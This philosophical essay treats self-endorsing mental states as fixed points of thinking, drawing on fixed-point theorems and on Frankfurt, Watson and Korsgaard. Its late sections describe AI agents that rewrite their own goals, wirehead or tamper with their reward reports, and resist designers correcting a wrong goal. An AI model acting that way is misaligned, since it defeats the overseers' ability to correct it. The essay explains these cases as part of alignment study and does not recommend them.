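# Fixed points in mind-space: mental states that endorse themselves, and whether they are good

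## Thinking as a function and states of mind as its fixed points

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, 1 is a fixed point of squaring because 1 squared is 1. We can treat thinking as a function that takes a person from one state of mind to another. Some states seem to lead only back to themselves, such as a settled faith, a settled doubt, a long depression, or a calm that survives bad news. Some of these states are also self-endorsing, meaning that a person in one of them judges, by the standards they hold in that state, that it is right to stay in it. Whether this approval is any sign that the state is good is a question for epistemology and ethics, and cases like wireheading make it hard to answer. In wireheading, a mind produces the signal of success directly, without the success that the signal should indicate, and might contentedly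 do so forever.

Stating the question exactly takes some vocabulary. Mind-space is the set of all states a mind could be in, with each state as one point. "State" has a broad sense here: it takes in beliefs, moods, aims, memories and habits of reasoning, whatever bears on what the mind will think next. The thinking function, T, is the rule that takes a state m to the state T(m) that thinking from m produces. One step of T can stand for a minute's reflection or a year's. A fixed point is then a state m for which

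T(m) = m.

If one round of thinking leaves a state of mind unchanged, further rounds will too. The entry *fixed point* in the online encyclopaedia nLab gives the same definition for any function from a set to itself, and its examples include the identity function, which leaves every element unchanged. Similarly, a mind that had stopped thinking altogether would be at a fixed point whatever state it was in. A state can therefore be fixed because thought keeps confirming it or because no thought takes place.

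A similar idea appeared earlier in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Heinz von Foerster proposed that the familiar objects of experience are fixed points of perceiving. In *On the Cybernetics of Fixed Points* (2001), the mathematician Louis Kauffman wrote this as O(A) = A, where O is the observer, treated as an operation, and A is the object. On this view, a chair is whatever stays the same however often one looks. Only the object is fixed, though, and the rest of the observer's mind can change.

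Formal work on thought as a repeated function goes back at least to the late 1990s. Albeverio, Kloeden and Khrennikov (1998) treated ideas as points in a space and modelled memory retrieval as the repeated application of a function to them. In *Toward an adequate mathematical model of mental space*, Khrennikov later wrote thinking as x(n+1) = f(x(n)), where each x is a mental state. The aim was a mathematical version of Freud, in which the unconscious takes a problem as a starting state and applies its function repeatedly until the process settles on a state, which consciousness receives as the solution. These models include no test of whether that state approves of itself. An essay in MIT Technology Review applied the idea to whole societies, and gave as a possible "societal fixed point" a population that watches online videos forever.

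### A worked example

Let x, a number between 0 and 1, be a person's confidence in some world-view, and suppose that one round of thinking changes it to

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

This formula could describe a person who calls to mind three considerations. Because a convinced person tends to read things favourably, each consideration seems to support the view with probability x. The new confidence is the probability that at least two of the three seem to support it, which is 3x²(1 − x) + x³, or 3x² − 2x³. Nobody has measured such a function in a real mind. It is used here because it is the smallest example with all the features needed later.

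The function's fixed points are the solutions of f(x) = x, which rearranges to x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0. They are 0 (complete rejection), 0.5 (an even balance) and 1 (complete conviction). If a person starts slightly to one side of a fixed point, what happens next depends greatly on which point it is.

| Rounds of thinking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.998 |
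| Start at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Start at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.002 |

Thinking carries nearby states towards 0 and 1, which are attracting fixed points, and away from 0.5, which is a repelling one. More generally, *Toward Psycho-robots* (Khrennikov, 2007) defines a point as an attractor if thinking that starts anywhere within some ball around the point approaches it. For a smooth function of one number, the slope at the fixed point provides a quick test. The slope of f is 6x(1 − x). At 0.5 it is 1.5, so a small departure from even balance grows by about half in each round. At 0 and 1 it is zero, so small departures shrink rapidly, and someone at 0.99 moves to about 0.9997 in one step.

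The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting states from which thinking ends there. Every starting confidence above 0.5 is in the basin of 1, every one below 0.5 is in the basin of 0, and the basin of 0.5 contains only 0.5. Two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 and reason in exactly the same way therefore end at 0 and 1. This happens whether or not the world-view is true, because its truth is not an input to the formula.

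Thinking may never settle, and may instead repeat a cycle of two or more states forever. The function f has no cycles, because each round raises confidence that is between 0.5 and 1 and lowers confidence that is between 0 and 0.5, so a state that changes never recurs. A cycle can arise if a contrarian reaches the usual verdict and then turns against it, so that the new confidence is 1 − f(x). Complete conviction then leads to complete rejection and back again. Even balance is still a fixed point and still repels nearby states. From 0.6, the contrarian's confidence goes to 0.352, then 0.716, 0.197 and 0.899, in widening swings that approach the cycle between 0 and 1. In Khrennikov's models, a mind caught in a cycle finds no solution to its problem.

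### What the fixed-point theorems promise

Mathematicians have proved many theorems showing that certain kinds of functions must have fixed points. Three families of these theorems matter here, but they are less reassuring than they may seem.

By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. Continuous means that small changes in the starting state make only small changes in the result. In ordinary space, a compact convex set is a bounded region that includes its own edges and contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the state is a single number between 0 and 1, the function's graph starts at or above the diagonal line y = x and ends at or below it, so an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere. Without these assumptions, there may be no fixed point. A person who jumps to 1 from any confidence up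 to 0.5, and to 0 from anything higher, has no fixed point because the jump lets the curve skip the diagonal. A mind whose states form a ring, which isn't convex, also has no fixed point if its thinking moves it a quarter of the way round each time.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how many fixed points there are, where they lie, or whether thinking ever reaches them. The function f meets all of the theorem's conditions and has three fixed points, one of which can be reached only by starting there. For the contrarian, the theorem guarantees only the even balance, and any small departure from it grows.

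Banach's theorem assumes much more. There must be a distance between states, and the function must be a contraction, meaning that one round of thinking brings any two states to at most r times their previous distance, with the same r below 1 for every pair. The conclusion is stronger too, since there is exactly one fixed point and repeated thinking approaches it from every starting state. nLab gives a short proof. Suppose two states are both fixed. Thinking leaves the distance between them unchanged, but a contraction shrinks any distance above zero, so the distance must be zero and the two states are the same. To see why repeated thinking converges, suppose the first round moves the mind a distance d. The next round moves it at most rd and the one after at most r²d, and these steps shrink fast enough for the sequence to converge to a point.

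That point has to exist, so the theorem also requires the space to be complete, meaning that it has no gaps where a limit ought to be. In one of Kauffman's examples, A starts at 1 and is repeatedly replaced by 1 + 1/A. The results are 2, 3/2, 5/3, 8/5 and so on, which approach 1.618..., the golden ratio. Every value in the sequence is a fraction but the golden ratio is not, so the sequence would have no limit in a space containing only fractions.

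A mind is contracting if, for example, each round of thinking takes confidence from x to 0.5x + 0.35. Someone who starts at 0 moves to 0.35, 0.525 and then 0.6125, while someone who starts at 1 moves to 0.85, 0.775 and then 0.7375. Both approach 0.7, and each round halves the gap between them. The function f is not a contraction over its whole range, since people at 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.1 apart before a round of thinking and 0.148 apart after it. It does contract near the ends. Between 0.8 and 1, its slope never exceeds 0.96 and it keeps confidence inside that range, so Banach's theorem applies to people who are already nearly convinced.

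Kauffman's paper is written as a conversation in a bar, and one exchange is about whether the starting point matters. The von Foerster character obtains the object A by letting the observer act without end, A = O(O(O(...))). A mathematician at the bar is puzzled that the answer seems to have no relation to how the process began. That is right for a contraction, which leads to the same fixed point from any starting point. But for f the result depends on the starting point, so an infinite string of O's with no beginning does not specify an answer.

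If human thinking were a contraction, any two minds with the same thinking function and the same information would converge, however far apart they started. Lasting disagreement between reflective people looks like evidence against this, but weak evidence, because real people have different information and probably different ways of thinking. Papers that model cognition this way tend to assume contraction where they need it. *S-AI-Recursive* (2026), a design for an AI system that reasons in repeated passes, calls a fixed point of the pass a "cognitive equilibrium". It gets at least one equilibrium from continuity and Brouwer's theorem, then adds a contraction condition to get a single one that every starting state approaches. Cattani and Monte-Serrat (2026), in *A Dynamical Framework for Cognitive Processes Based on Transformations and Semantic Equivalence*, also rely on contraction for the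 stability of interpretations. But their numerical example, which sends x to tanh(x + α sin x) before grouping similar results, is not a contraction for any positive α. Its slope at zero is 1 + α, so zero repels nearby points, and there is at least one other fixed point on each side.

nLab's entry also includes a theorem that uses order in place of distance, due to Knaster and Tarski. If the states form a complete lattice, an ordering in which every collection has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, then any function that preserves the order has a fixed point, whether or not it is continuous. The function f qualifies, since more confidence before a round means more after it. Here too there may be many fixed points.

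Lawvere's theorem differs in that it concerns self-reference. *The Theorem Behind the Twist* states informally that it applies where functions on a structure can themselves be objects in that structure. If every function from a set to itself is represented by some member of the set, then every such function has a fixed point. In Kauffman's construction, each state also encodes a rule, and XX is the result of applying the rule X to X itself. Given any function O, define a new rule G by GX = O(XX). Applying G to itself gives GG = O(GG), so GG is a fixed point of O. The construction involves no repetition, and *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) points out that this kind of self-reference need not set off an uncontrolled recursion.

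Lawvere's theorem assumes a set with a member for every function on itself, and concludes that every such function has a fixed point. No ordinary set with two or more members meets this assumption, because if a and b are two of its members, the function that sends a to b and everything else to a has no fixed point. The theorem is therefore useful only where fewer functions are permitted, as in formal languages that can describe their own operations. The fixed point can also be strange. Applied to negation, the construction yields a sentence equivalent to its own denial, which Kauffman treats as neither true nor false. The theorem is thus relevant to beliefs about one's own beliefs, but it gives no reason to expect that a person who keeps thinking will reach a fixed point.

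### Input, memory and noise

Probably no waking human being satisfies T(m) = m exactly. Minds receive new information, remember that time has passed, and are constantly disturbed by small accidents. The definition needs to be changed to account for each of these.

Memory is the most immediate problem. If a state includes the memory of having thought the matter over five times, the next state includes the memory of six, so the two differ. The remedy is to specify in what respect a state is fixed. Cattani and Monte-Serrat do this by grouping states with the same meaning and following the groups. Their numerical example counts two states as the same when they lie within a small distance ε of each other, but this fails as a way of forming groups because a chain of small differences can add up to a large one. Khrennikov does something similar with more structure. He represents mental states as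 strings of digits, with the most important digit first, and two states are close if they agree on a long opening stretch. Two binary strings that share exactly their first three digits are 1/8 apart. An "association" is a ball of nearby states, and an "idea" is a collection of such balls. Individual states can then cycle while the idea they belong to settles down, just as a person's thoughts may never repeat although their religion stays the same.

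In this weaker sense, a state is fixed in some respect only if that respect stays the same at every later step. One step without change is not enough, since a believer's confidence may hold steady this year while private doubts build up in memory and overturn it the next.

Self-examination raises a related difficulty. *Complementarity of Process and Substance*, which also pictures the mental state as a point moving among stable and unstable equilibria, holds that observing one's own mind inevitably changes its state. If so, a person who stops to check whether their calm is a fixed point changes their state by checking. It makes sense to count the checking as part of T. A calm that lasts only while it goes unexamined is then not a fixed point for anyone who habitually examines their own mind.

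When new information arrives, the thinking function depends on both the present state m and the input i, so a state can be fixed under one input and not under another. This problem arises in *S-AI-Recursive* with background signals called hormones. The paper's simplest convergence result holds these signals constant. When they can change along with the state, the guaranteed rate of convergence is no better and may be worse.

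In the worked example, small but steady evidence can change a mind that a larger single shock cannot. Take someone at 0, who completely rejects the world-view. A single shock has to lift their confidence above 0.5, or thinking will bring it back down to 0, so a shock of 0.4 has no lasting effect. Suppose instead that favourable evidence adds a constant amount c after every round, with confidence capped at 1. If c is 0.05, there is still an attracting fixed point near 0.06, so the person goes on rejecting the world-view almost completely. This low fixed point disappears once c passes about 0.096. If c is 0.1, confidence therefore rises gradually until it reaches 1.

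A person at exactly 0.5, a repelling fixed point, stays there only if nothing disturbs them. Random disturbances, however small, will eventually push them into one basin or the other, so only attracting fixed points last in a noisy mind. Even these withstand only disturbances up to a certain size. A shock that takes a firm believer from 1 down to 0.7 wears off within a few rounds of thinking, but one that takes them down to 0.4 ends in complete rejection.

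## What self-endorsement adds to stability

A person can return to the same state of mind after every small shock without thinking it is a good state to be in. Stability is therefore separate from self-endorsement. Satisfaction, which means having no inclination to change the state, lies between the two.

Ordinary cases show that stability and self-endorsement can occur separately. Dreamless sleep is stable because the sleeper has no thoughts, and the sleeper neither wants to leave it nor approves of it. Someone in a worry loop goes over the same possible disaster every night and badly wants to stop. The individual thoughts vary but the preoccupation stays, so the loop is a fixed point in the weaker sense that ignores such detail. A smoker who resolves on New Year's Eve never to smoke again fully approves of the resolution, but has lost it by the middle of January. The conviction of a lifelong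 pacifist who has heard all the usual arguments has both properties, since more thinking doesn't change it and the pacifist believes it would be wrong to abandon it.

| State | Does thinking leave it unchanged? | Is the person free of any inclination to change it? | Does the person judge that it ought to stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleep | Yes | Yes | No judgement |
| Worry loop | Yes | No | No |
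| Fragile resolve | No | Yes, while it lasts | Yes, while it lasts |
| Settled conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A person can endorse a state without being satisfied with it. For example, a monk may judge that he ought to keep his vocation while longing to leave it.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what it is to endorse one's own state of mind in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reprinted in the anthology *Free Will* (Watson 1982). The essay is about free will, but its concepts also apply to self-endorsing mental states.

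A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to be their will. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but who has no wish to take the drug and may even make sure that he can't.

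Frankfurt holds that only a being with second-order volitions is a person. He calls the others "wantons" and gives small children and animals as examples, though he allows that some adults may be wantons too. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it.

Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving, fights it and always loses. The wanton addict has no view about it. The willing addict is delighted with it. All three keep taking the drug, so an observer who looked only at their behaviour would see the same fixed point in each.

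The willing and unwilling addicts would respond differently if something weakened the craving. Frankfurt says that the willing addict would try to renew it if he noticed it fading. Suppose that the physiological cause of the addiction disappears, and that the craving, measured from 0 to 1, then loses a tenth of its strength each week. The unwilling addict gladly lets it fade, and after ten weeks a craving that began at 1 has fallen to about 0.35. The willing addict restores half of whatever is missing after each week's loss, so a craving of strength c becomes 0.45c + 0.5. This is a contraction, so the craving approaches about 0.91 from any starting strength. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism seems general. Endorsement gives a person a reason to repair a damaged state, and can turn a state that would otherwise decay into an attracting fixed point. This works only if the approval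 outlasts the damage, which it does not in the case of the New Year's resolve.

Rejecting a state need not make it less stable. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) retells David Velleman's argument about Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman argued that the patient's effort to disown the hatred made him ill, because keeping the two emotions apart let each survive at full strength. Frankfurt replied that repression pushes a desire out of consciousness, whereas a person can disown a desire and remain fully aware of it. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out that fighting a state can sometimes keep it going, as seems to happen when people lie awake worrying about how much they worry.

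On this account, endorsing a mental state does not show that it is good. Frankfurt states in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought or a moral view. These volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

### The regress, and satisfaction as a way out

If approving of a desire means having a further desire about it, we can ask whether the person approves of that one too. In Frankfurt's example, someone wants to concentrate on his work and wants this desire to prevail. We can then ask whether he also wants to want it to prevail. Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to the series, and remarked that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from continuing it forever. In 1971 he answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a first-order desire, because the commitment then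 "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask.

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) objected that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to an inner conflict only increases the number of contenders. A person could be a wanton about second-order desires, not caring which of them won, and the same could happen at every higher level. Watson therefore thought it arbitrary to call a commitment decisive, since doing so merely declares that the series of higher-order desires stops there.

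Frankfurt's first reply came in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) reconstructs it as a comparison with arithmetic. Someone can check a sum any number of times, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once they believe, without reservation, that every further accurate check would give the same answer. This is very nearly an appeal to a fixed point, because the person stops when they expect further checking to leave the result unchanged. The reply meets the charge of arbitrariness, but the expectation may be false, and the smoker on New Year's Eve holds it as firmly as anyone. Rostbøll also credits the philosopher Michael Bratman with the objection that people sometimes make decisions without identifying with them.

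In *The Faintest Passion*, a 1991 address published in 1992, Frankfurt stopped relying on decisions and instead required that the person be satisfied with the endorsing desire. Satisfaction, in the words Peeters quotes, is a state of the whole psychic system constituted by "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". It requires no belief, feeling, attitude or intention about that condition. Frankfurt defines satisfaction as an absence because, if it were another attitude, someone could ask whether the person was satisfied with that attitude, and the series would start again.

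This is close to the definition of a fixed point, since both define a state by the absence of change. How close depends on what "tendency" covers. If it covers every way in which thinking might change the mind, then being satisfied with one's whole condition is the same as being at a fixed point of T. If it covers only what the person is inclined to do, someone can be at a fixed point without being satisfied, or satisfied without being at a fixed point. The worrier is at a fixed point and is strongly inclined to leave it, but fails to. The smoker is not inclined to give up the resolve, but thinking erodes it anyway. The two notions would coincide in a mind that changed whenever it was inclined to and only then, but human minds are not much like that.

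One objection is that too many things can remove the wish to change, including resignation, boredom and exhaustion. Peeters presses this objection, again drawing on Velleman, who describes depression and ennui as a lack of will under a psychic weight that most people would regard as alien to the sufferer. (Whether depression is a stable state is a separate and partly empirical question.) Dreamless sleep is the extreme case, because the sleeper has no wishes at all.

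Offering an effortless remedy would sort only some of the cases. Some exhausted people would take it at once, which shows that they were inclined to change all along but lacked the energy. The test fails for deeper apathy because the apathetic person may decline, and so may the person Frankfurt has in mind. That person perhaps knows of an improvement that would require no net sacrifice and, as Rostbøll quotes Frankfurt, "simply does not care".

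Frankfurt foresaw this problem. He required the absence of any wish to change to be reflective, meaning that it must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of their own condition. This excludes the sleeper, and also most exhausted people, whose wish to change has been removed by fatigue rather than evaluation. Rostbøll doubts that Frankfurt can consistently require this, because evaluating one's condition means taking a stance on it, which brings back the regress. Without a stance, the satisfied person looks much like the wanton, who also does not care.

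This dilemma seems less tight than Rostbøll makes it. An evaluation can cause satisfaction without being part of it. Someone might examine their life at forty, find nothing they want to change, and never raise the question again, without needing a second evaluation to certify the first. The harder problem is that a resigned person can also meet Frankfurt's requirement that their lack of interest in change come from understanding and evaluation. They may examine their situation carefully, conclude that nothing can be done about it, and therefore stop wanting anything different. Telling the two people apart requires knowing whether each judged their state worth keeping or hopeless to try to leave. Satisfaction can follow from either judgment, but self-endorsement requires the first.

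*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a later reappraisal, defends Frankfurt by arguing that critics keep looking for normative foundations when he was trying to explain how to avoid being passive in what one cares about. This may well be right as a defence of a theory of autonomy, but it doesn't help us tell when approval is a good sign. Vida Yao instead criticizes Frankfurt, arguing that wholeheartedness, his name for being satisfied and undivided, does not deserve to be treated as an ideal.

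### Where approval gets its authority

Watson proposed looking for authority in what a person values, as distinct from what they desire, rather than in the order of a desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet and yet see no good in doing so, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. A person's values, for Watson, are the principles and ends that they would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. People usually first ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and then want one desire to win over another because of the answer.

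On this view, a willing addict endorses his addiction because he thinks it is part of a life worth living, and his second-order volition is a by-product of that judgement. This fits the idea of a self-endorsing state better than Frankfurt's hierarchy of wants does, because self-endorsement involves a judgement. It also explains the monk, who values monastic life even though his strongest desires are to leave the monastery.

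Watson adds that nobody can step back from all their values at once, because a person can disown some values only from the standpoint of others they still hold. The worrier condemns the worrying because they value sleep, or their family's patience, and they are not condemning those values when they do so. If this is right, no mind capable of judging can reject itself completely, and any mind with values endorses itself at least in part, so partial self-endorsement is unsurprising.

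Neither account specifies where the approval must come from. In the introduction to his anthology, Watson asks whether second-order volitions might work perfectly well for the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members to love their place in it. He thinks that brainwashing calls for a different treatment from compulsion, and concedes in a footnote that the point counts equally against his own essay. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), Bratman proposes instead that identifying with a desire means deciding to treat it as a reason in one's planning and acting. This gives the desire a role in the person's thinking, not just a place in a hierarchy, but conditioned people can treat their conditioned desires as reasons too.

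In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1992) asks for more than present approval. She starts from the possibility that people who came to understand why they have moral motives might stop respecting them. In her view, morality has authority over people if they reflect on the true account of those motives and still find themselves inclined to accept what morality asks of them. She finds the same pattern in Kant, for whom each impulse has to pass a test of reflective endorsement, rather than knowledge or truth, before a person may adopt it as a reason for action.

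In terms of the thinking function, Korsgaard's test requires approval that survives further thinking. The sleeper never takes the test, and the worrier fails it. The pacifist passes, provided they have really examined the conviction. The smoker's result depends on why they relapsed. If they thought again and decided the resolve was pointless, it did not survive reflection. If a craving overpowered them at a party and they still think the resolve was right, it passed the test but failed to govern what they did.

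Surviving reflection counts for more in some minds than in others. In the worked example of confidence x, a person with complete conviction reads every consideration as favourable, so their reflection is bound to endorse that conviction. This is less of a problem for someone whose way of weighing considerations does not depend on the view being tested. How independent the test is of the state therefore matters at least as much as how many times the state has passed it.

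Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, rather than passively observe what the unreflective self believes and does. A person might closely watch their moods come and go without approving or disapproving of them. Their state could then be stable and thoroughly examined without being endorsed. The natural answer is that people have to act, and someone who knowingly lets an impulse move them has let it count as a reason. This is fairly persuasive for impulses, but much less so for background moods and beliefs that no action depends on.

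Critics have also complained that Korsgaard's test makes wrongdoing hard to understand. *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity* records the objection that, on her account, actions that spring from non-moral identities are "not free" because full reflection would not endorse them. Fritz McDonald argues that the account leaves too little room for responsibility for wrong or imprudent acts, and prefers Frankfurt's for that reason. The same feature affects whether self-endorsement can be a sign of goodness. If only what survives ideal reflection counts as endorsed, and ideal reflection leads to morality, then every truly endorsed state is morally acceptable by definition, and the willing addict and the contented fanatic only seem to approve of themselves. Whether self-endorsed states are good remains an open question only if endorsement means approval by the standards the person actually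 holds. Whether those standards would survive further reflection is then a separate question.

### Approving of oneself and accepting nothing else

An agent that approves of staying as it is may find staying acceptable, or it may find nothing else acceptable. Research on artificial agents that can redesign themselves makes this distinction precise. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given a choice of how to build a successor or rewrite its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks the same way in that regard. Reflective consistency is a weaker condition, which requires only that the agent would approve of a successor like itself.

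Yudkowsky illustrates the gap with a satisficer, an agent content with any option that is good enough. Suppose it accepts any action with an expected score of at least 10. It would approve of building another satisficer if it expected a score of 12 from doing so. It would also approve of building a maximiser, which always takes the option with the highest expected score, if it expected a score of 50. The satisficer is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It can approve of becoming something else without being dissatisfied with itself, because a future in which it has changed can still be good enough.

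Let A(m) be the set of states that a mind in state m would accept as its next state. Reflective consistency requires that m belong to A(m). Reflective stability requires that A(m) contain only states that resemble m in the relevant respect. Reflective consistency alone gives little protection over time, because an agent can approve of itself at every step and still change permanently. If the satisficer redesigns itself repeatedly, with a one-in-ten chance of choosing the maximiser each time, the chance that it is still a satisficer after twenty redesigns is 0.9 to the twentieth power, about 12 per cent. The reverse change is rare, since a maximiser builds a satisficer only if no other design has a higher expected score.

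As Peeters notes, Frankfurt's satisfied person has no interest in changing but might accept a change that someone else proposed. The willing addict is closer to reflective stability because he would fight to restore a fading craving. So is Gandhi in the thought experiment where he refuses a pill that would make him want to kill.

Yudkowsky's clear example of reflective stability is an agent that values only paperclips and would build only other agents that value only paperclips. He warns against reading "stable" as "good", since most people would much prefer such an agent to change. The agent is also stable only "in some regard", namely its goal. It would welcome changes to almost anything else about itself, such as better arithmetic or a faster memory in its successor, if they yielded more paperclips.

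## Why a stable state need not meet one's goals

A stable state can fail by the goals of the person who is in it, and not just by other people's. The argument takes four steps:

1. Whether a state m is a fixed point depends only on m and on the thinking function T.
2. Whether a person in m achieves their goal depends on something further, usually on how things stand outside the mind.
3. This further thing can vary while m and T stay the same.
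4. So a person can be at a fixed point without achieving their goal.

Suppose a woman wants her brother to be safe at sea and has settled into confidence that he is. His ship may be in port, or it may have sunk an hour ago without anyone knowing. Her state of mind and her way of thinking are the same in both cases, so she is at a fixed point either way, but she has what she wants only if the ship is in port.

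The ship is not part of her state of mind, so it doesn't help to object that her goal is. A better objection is that some goals concern only the mind. If a person wants only to stop changing their mind, reaching a fixed point achieves that goal, and the second premise is false for it. Most inner goals are not like this. The worrier, for example, wants peace of mind and is stuck in a stable state without it.

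The woman's confidence would collapse if she heard of a wreck, so if it lasts for years while news keeps arriving, that is some evidence that her brother is alive. The evidence is stronger the more reliably bad news would reach her.

The function f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ from the worked example gives the argument some numbers. Suppose the person wants their confidence in the world-view to match the evidence, and the evidence supports a confidence of 0.3. Score each state as 1 − |x − 0.3|, so that 0.3 scores 1 and every other state scores less. Someone who starts at 0.3 has exactly what they want, and one round of thinking moves them to 0.216. Further rounds take them to 0.120, 0.040 and on towards 0, which scores 0.7. The other attracting point, 1, scores only 0.3. Someone who starts at 0.45 passes close to the best state and keeps going:

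| Rounds of thinking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.336 | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Goal score | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.871 | 0.777 |

Of the three fixed points, the even balance at 0.5 has the highest score, 0.8, but it is unstable because it repels nearby states. The formula for f does not contain 0.3, so there was no reason to expect thinking to stop there. If the evidence had supported a confidence of 1, the upper attracting point would have happened to be the best state.

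### When stability would guarantee success

Stability would guarantee success, in the sense of reaching the best state there is, if three conditions held:

- Thinking always moves the person to a state with a higher goal score if any available state has one.
- Every state is available at every step.
- Thinking never alters the goal.

Suppose that all three hold and that m is a fixed point. Thinking does not move the person away from m, so no available state scores higher. Since every state is available, m is a global optimum. The goal is still the one the person started with, so m is the best state by that goal.

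Even this result is modest, because the best state may still be a poor one, and thinking may never reach it. A mind that improves its score at every move must eventually run out of improvements if there are finitely many states, but if there are infinitely many, the score could keep rising forever, from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and so on. The score also has to measure how well a state actually serves the goal, because a person who improves only their own estimate of this may stop at a state that merely looks best.

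A mind that can pass up improvements may stop improving through inertia. Ed Boyden worried about this in his MIT Technology Review essay on societal fixed points. He thought that people who predict ever more intelligent machines pay too little attention to motivation. A very intelligent being might work out that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, conclude that inventing anything smarter is pointless, and play video games until then.

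Boyden defined a societal fixed point as a state that reinforces itself and so preserves the status quo. Such a state could be peaceful but extremely boring. He suggested that a society might reach it through technologies that grab attention, because something that simulates the satisfaction people seek can take over their motivation, as addictive drugs do. He wanted design rules to keep technology from leading people into such states. His essay is speculative, and boredom is an odd thing to fear in a stable society, since bored people tend to look for something else to do. A society that would bore us but absorbs the people in it would be more stable.

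A mind that cannot reach every state directly can stop at a local optimum, a state better than every state it can reach in one step but worse than some state further away. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, describes natural selection as a machine that works this way. It accepts a small mutation if it raises reproductive capacity at once, rejects it otherwise, and halts when it would reject every mutation that could occur. Such a machine cannot use indirect strategies. If state A scores 5, B scores 3 and C scores 9, and the only route from A to C goes through B, a machine at A rejects B and never reaches C.

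The machine also cannot wait for a better mutation. Suppose now that A scores 3, B scores 5 and C scores 9, and that A can mutate into B or C, but B cannot mutate into C. If the mutation to B occurs first, the machine accepts it and can no longer reach C. Its final state therefore depends on the random order in which mutations occur.

Elster thought people differ from natural selection here because they can turn down a small gain for a larger one later, and can make an investment that leaves them worse off at first. In his view, a person's failure to reach the global optimum therefore calls for a special explanation. This seems too generous when the thing to be changed is one's own mind. A shy person can plan for a year of awkward parties because they can picture the easier life that might follow. But if a believer can find out what life without faith is like only by losing their faith, they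 can't picture that life beforehand and plan for it.

If thinking can alter the goal, a person may end up in a state that is best by their later goals but poor by their earlier ones. For example, a painter takes a job in a bank to pay for a studio, comes to care about promotion, and ten years later has an excellent banking career but still no studio. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an artificial agent that can rewrite its own goal would do so. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that scores every situation as 1.

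The agent's next action depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it weights each step's score at 0.9 times the weight of the step before, and expects an average score of 0.6 from playing honestly. Honest play then totals 6, while the maximum score of 1 at every step would total 10. An agent that Everitt and colleagues call "hedonistic" judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment, so it can get the full 10 by rewriting its goal, however badly it then plays. An "ignorant" agent judges by its current goal but doesn't foresee that a rewrite will change its later choices, so it is indifferent to rewriting and might do it by accident. A "realistic" agent foresees this effect, judges it by its current goal, and makes only changes that leave its play as good as before.

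An agent will not change its own goal if it can predict what the change would do and judges the result by its current goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that some standard learning agents lack one or the other of these abilities. Even an agent with both might tamper with the program that reports its wins, which is a form of wireheading. And if its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake.

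### Gandhi and the pill

Gandhi's refusal of the pill that would make him want to kill is the best-known case of a mind protecting its goal. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains that he refuses because he expects the pill would lead him to murder people, which he judges bad by his current values. Similarly, the paperclip agent refuses to change its goal because a version of itself that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. But Arbital also notes that an agent that wants to keep its goal may lack the skill to improve itself without changing it.

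In some circumstances Gandhi should take the pill by his own standards. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes one kind of case, in which other agents can at least partly see an agent's goals and would treat it better if it had different ones. Suppose a warlord will spare a hundred villagers only if Gandhi really becomes willing to kill, and the warlord can check. If the new Gandhi would probably kill two people, taking the pill serves the old Gandhi's wish for fewer deaths. An agent so powerful that it didn't matter how others treated it would not have this reason to change.

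*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational, that is, without failing to take the means to any goal it has at the time. Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she doesn't paint, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall, so she never neglects a goal she has at the time.

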